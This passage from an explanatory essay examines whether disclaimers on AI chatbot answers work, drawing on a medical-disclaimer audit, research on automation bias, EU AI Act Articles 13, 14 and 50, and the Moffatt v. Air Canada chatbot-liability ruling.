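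Disclaimers were rare on some questions where a wrong answer could do immediate harm. Across all the models, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about the safety and interactions of medicines. The patient who asked earlier whether she could take ibuprofen with a blood thinner would almost never have seen one. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in only 0.3% of answers to questions like hers.

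On images, more accurate models attached fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). Sharma and colleagues see this as a safety concern, because even a very accurate model is no substitute for a doctor. But a general warning helps less as errors become rarer, so a developer could reasonably drop it. The audit can't show whether any developer reasoned this way, because companies don't publish how they decide when to show disclaimers.

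Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. The advice to adapt it has better support, since hedges on particular answers can have effects that a blanket notice can't. The models already adapted their disclaimers a little. GPT-4 Turbo added them to 52% of its answers about the mammograms most suggestive of cancer, against 34% for mammograms overall. This directs caution to the cases where an error would do the most harm, but those may not be the cases where an error is most likely, because an obvious tumour can be the easiest to read.

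The audit tested models through developer interfaces, so it didn't measure footers. A ChatGPT user in 2025 could get an answer without a disclaimer and still see the standard footer below it. The decline therefore matters most in other companies' products, where users see a notice only if the company adds one. The audit didn't include models released after early 2025.

### Whether users notice

A footer can work only if people read it, and studies of chatbot warnings seldom measure whether they do. When a notice changes nothing, as in the trial with medical students, the participants may have overlooked it, dismissed it, or already known what it said. Eye tracking or a recall test could separate these explanations, especially in a study comparing new users with people who had used the same chatbot for a year.

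Indirect evidence suggests that people don't often ask whether an answer is true. Blanchard and colleagues cite research by Clare and Levine, who found that people rarely assess the truth of what they hear in ordinary conversation unless something prompts them. They also describe a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, who logged how 77 people worked with a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. The people who over-relied most tended to skip the initial reading of the task and to copy whole paragraphs. Some people hesitated over the misinformation but still accepted it. A notice might make people hesitate, but these people also needed help with what to do next.

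The people who would benefit most from a warning may be the least likely to look for one. Blanchard and colleagues report that consumers who know less about AI are more receptive to it because they are more likely to find it magical, though nobody has yet studied whether they also rely on it more. In a survey of knowledge workers, those more confident in generative AI reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in their own ability at the task reported more.

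A permanent notice also has the weakness of an alarm that never stops. If a chatbot is wrong in 2% of its answers and the footer appears under all of them, the footer has a predictive value of 2%. For a user who asks ten questions a day, it would appear about 3,650 times a year, 73 of them under a wrong answer, so ignoring it would be reasonable.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their risk. Its rules on error rates and automation bias apply only to high-risk systems, such as AI used in education, credit scoring or asylum decisions, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

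Article 13 of the Act covers error rates by requiring the instructions for use to include "the level of accuracy, including its metrics" that testing has established and that can be expected in use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page still lists accuracy among the required information after the July 2026 amendment.

The instructions go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and not necessarily to the person at the screen. A hospital could receive a full table of error rates that its radiologists never see. The clause also leaves the choice of metrics open. A provider could state that an alarm is 95% accurate even if, as in the earlier example, only 28% of its alarms are right where it is used. The provider may not know how common real problems are there, so the deployer would have to work out the predictive value.

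Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system so that the people who oversee it can "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the text as of 27 July 2026 and marks no changes to the article.

The dates changed to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page. The amendment entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's note. In the preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blame delays, including the late preparation of technical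 standards, for a heavier compliance burden than they had expected.

The amendment also softened Article 4, which had required providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. According to the preamble, they should now have to "take measures to support" that literacy. Article 4 was the part of the Act most likely to lead to teaching about automation bias in offices whose staff use an ordinary chatbot.

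Members of the public who use a chatbot get a different protection. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, and the European Commission gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the article's transparency duties. This disclosure does not warn people about errors, and someone who knows they are talking to a machine can still assume it is right.

### Is a duty to make people aware worth having?

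Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They fear that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They argue instead that providers should have to take measures that work, because the article requires oversight to be effective and the point of making people aware of a bias is to reduce it.

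The text gives some support to this, since it says people should "remain" aware, and one slide on a training day is unlikely to make awareness last. The same paragraph requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, the Act also forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with an exception for some law enforcement and border uses. Skitka's two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone, but they shared the monitoring, and two people who each have to check the match themselves may do better.

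The experiments modestly support the duty, even on the weaker reading. Skitka's bias briefing took a few minutes and, together with an order to check, cut commission errors by about a third. Awareness is also the first of Wilson and Brekke's conditions for correcting a bias, though it isn't sufficient. A provider that has to explain automation bias may also have to think about where its own system encourages it.

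The Act puts the explicit duty on the provider, but the deployer controls many causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the deployer determines staff workload, fatigue and accountability. A bank that gives a loan officer 200 applications a day can undo the effect of a briefing. Article 26 already requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support. Laux and Ruschemeier propose interpreting this requirement to include awareness of automation bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes.

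Proving a violation would be difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision rarely shows that a bias caused it. If an overseer reviews 50 outputs a day and one of them is wrong, estimating the share of wrong outputs that this person accepts, to within 10 percentage points, would take about 100 wrong outputs, or about five months of work. Someone would also have to establish afterwards which outputs were wrong. In hiring, the provider, the employer and a court may disagree about what counts as a fair result. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on psychologists, who could examine the information that overseers received and time stamps showing how long they spent on each decision.

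An organisation could get better evidence by planting known errors, as Skitka did in the simulator. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing a particular oversight arrangement could become the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose that cost for every high-risk system. As a cheaper alternative, they want the technical standards to refer to the current state of research, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies verified by psychologists.

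Laux and Ruschemeier also recognise that a duty aimed only at over-reliance can encourage under-reliance. A provider worried about a fine has a reason to design a system that makes overseers reject too much of its advice. The Act doesn't mention under-reliance, and they read this omission as a possible choice to tolerate human error so long as machines don't take over decisions. That choice may harm others, such as an applicant whose loan a wary officer refuses despite correct advice to approve it.

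Some systems will be exempt from the duty. A provider can assess for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. But automation bias can make people defer to a system that is only meant to support them, so the exemption may remove the duty in cases where people need it.

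Under data protection law, by contrast, the EU's Court of Justice has looked at reliance itself, which most of the experiments also measure. In its *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores, it asked whether the automated score had decisively shaped the final decision, even if a person had the formal power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet its AI Act duties on awareness and still be making automated decisions under that test.

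### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A notice may do little to protect the company that posts it. The best-known case about a chatbot's wrong advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after travel.

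Moffatt also telephoned the airline that day to ask how large the discount would be. There is no evidence that the representative mentioned the rule about applying afterwards. Moffatt had checked only the amount, so the error went undiscovered. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It saw no reason why customers should have to double-check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

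The decision doesn't mention an error notice, so it doesn't settle what effect one would have had. The airline also relied on contract terms that it never submitted, so that defence went untested. A prominent warning that the chatbot could be wrong about fares might have made Moffatt's reliance look less reasonable. But it would not have improved the chatbot's accuracy, which the airline had failed to take care over. The decision is also a weak precedent. Steve Hedley, a law academic, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis when he circulated it to colleagues.

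By the earlier arithmetic, Moffatt should have clicked the link. If clicking takes a dollar's worth of time and catches 80% of errors, and a mistake costs $650, checking is worthwhile whenever the chatbot is wrong more than about once in 500 answers. The tribunal's rule still makes sense, because Air Canada could correct the answer once for everybody, while each customer would have had to check it separately. Making the airline pay also gives it a reason to find such errors. A notice that shifted the loss to customers would weaken that reason, even if few of them read it.

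Companies have legal reasons to post notices whether or not the notices change what users do. Business Law Today concluded from Moffatt that companies using AI tools should have policies that warn consumers of any limitations. According to ConductAtlas' *Liability and Warranty Disclaimer for AI Outputs*, OpenAI's terms of use don't guarantee accuracy, and users rely on the output at their own risk. ConductAtlas found similar clauses on 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks. These clauses are meant for legal disputes and would serve that purpose even if no user read them.

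The same company usually also advertises the product. Blanchard and colleagues point out that marketing an AI tool as reliable or already vetted can suppress the scepticism its disclaimer is meant to raise. The US Federal Trade Commission began a campaign against deceptive claims about AI in 2024, and one of its cases ended with a $193,000 penalty for DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot, without evidence, as the equivalent of a human lawyer.
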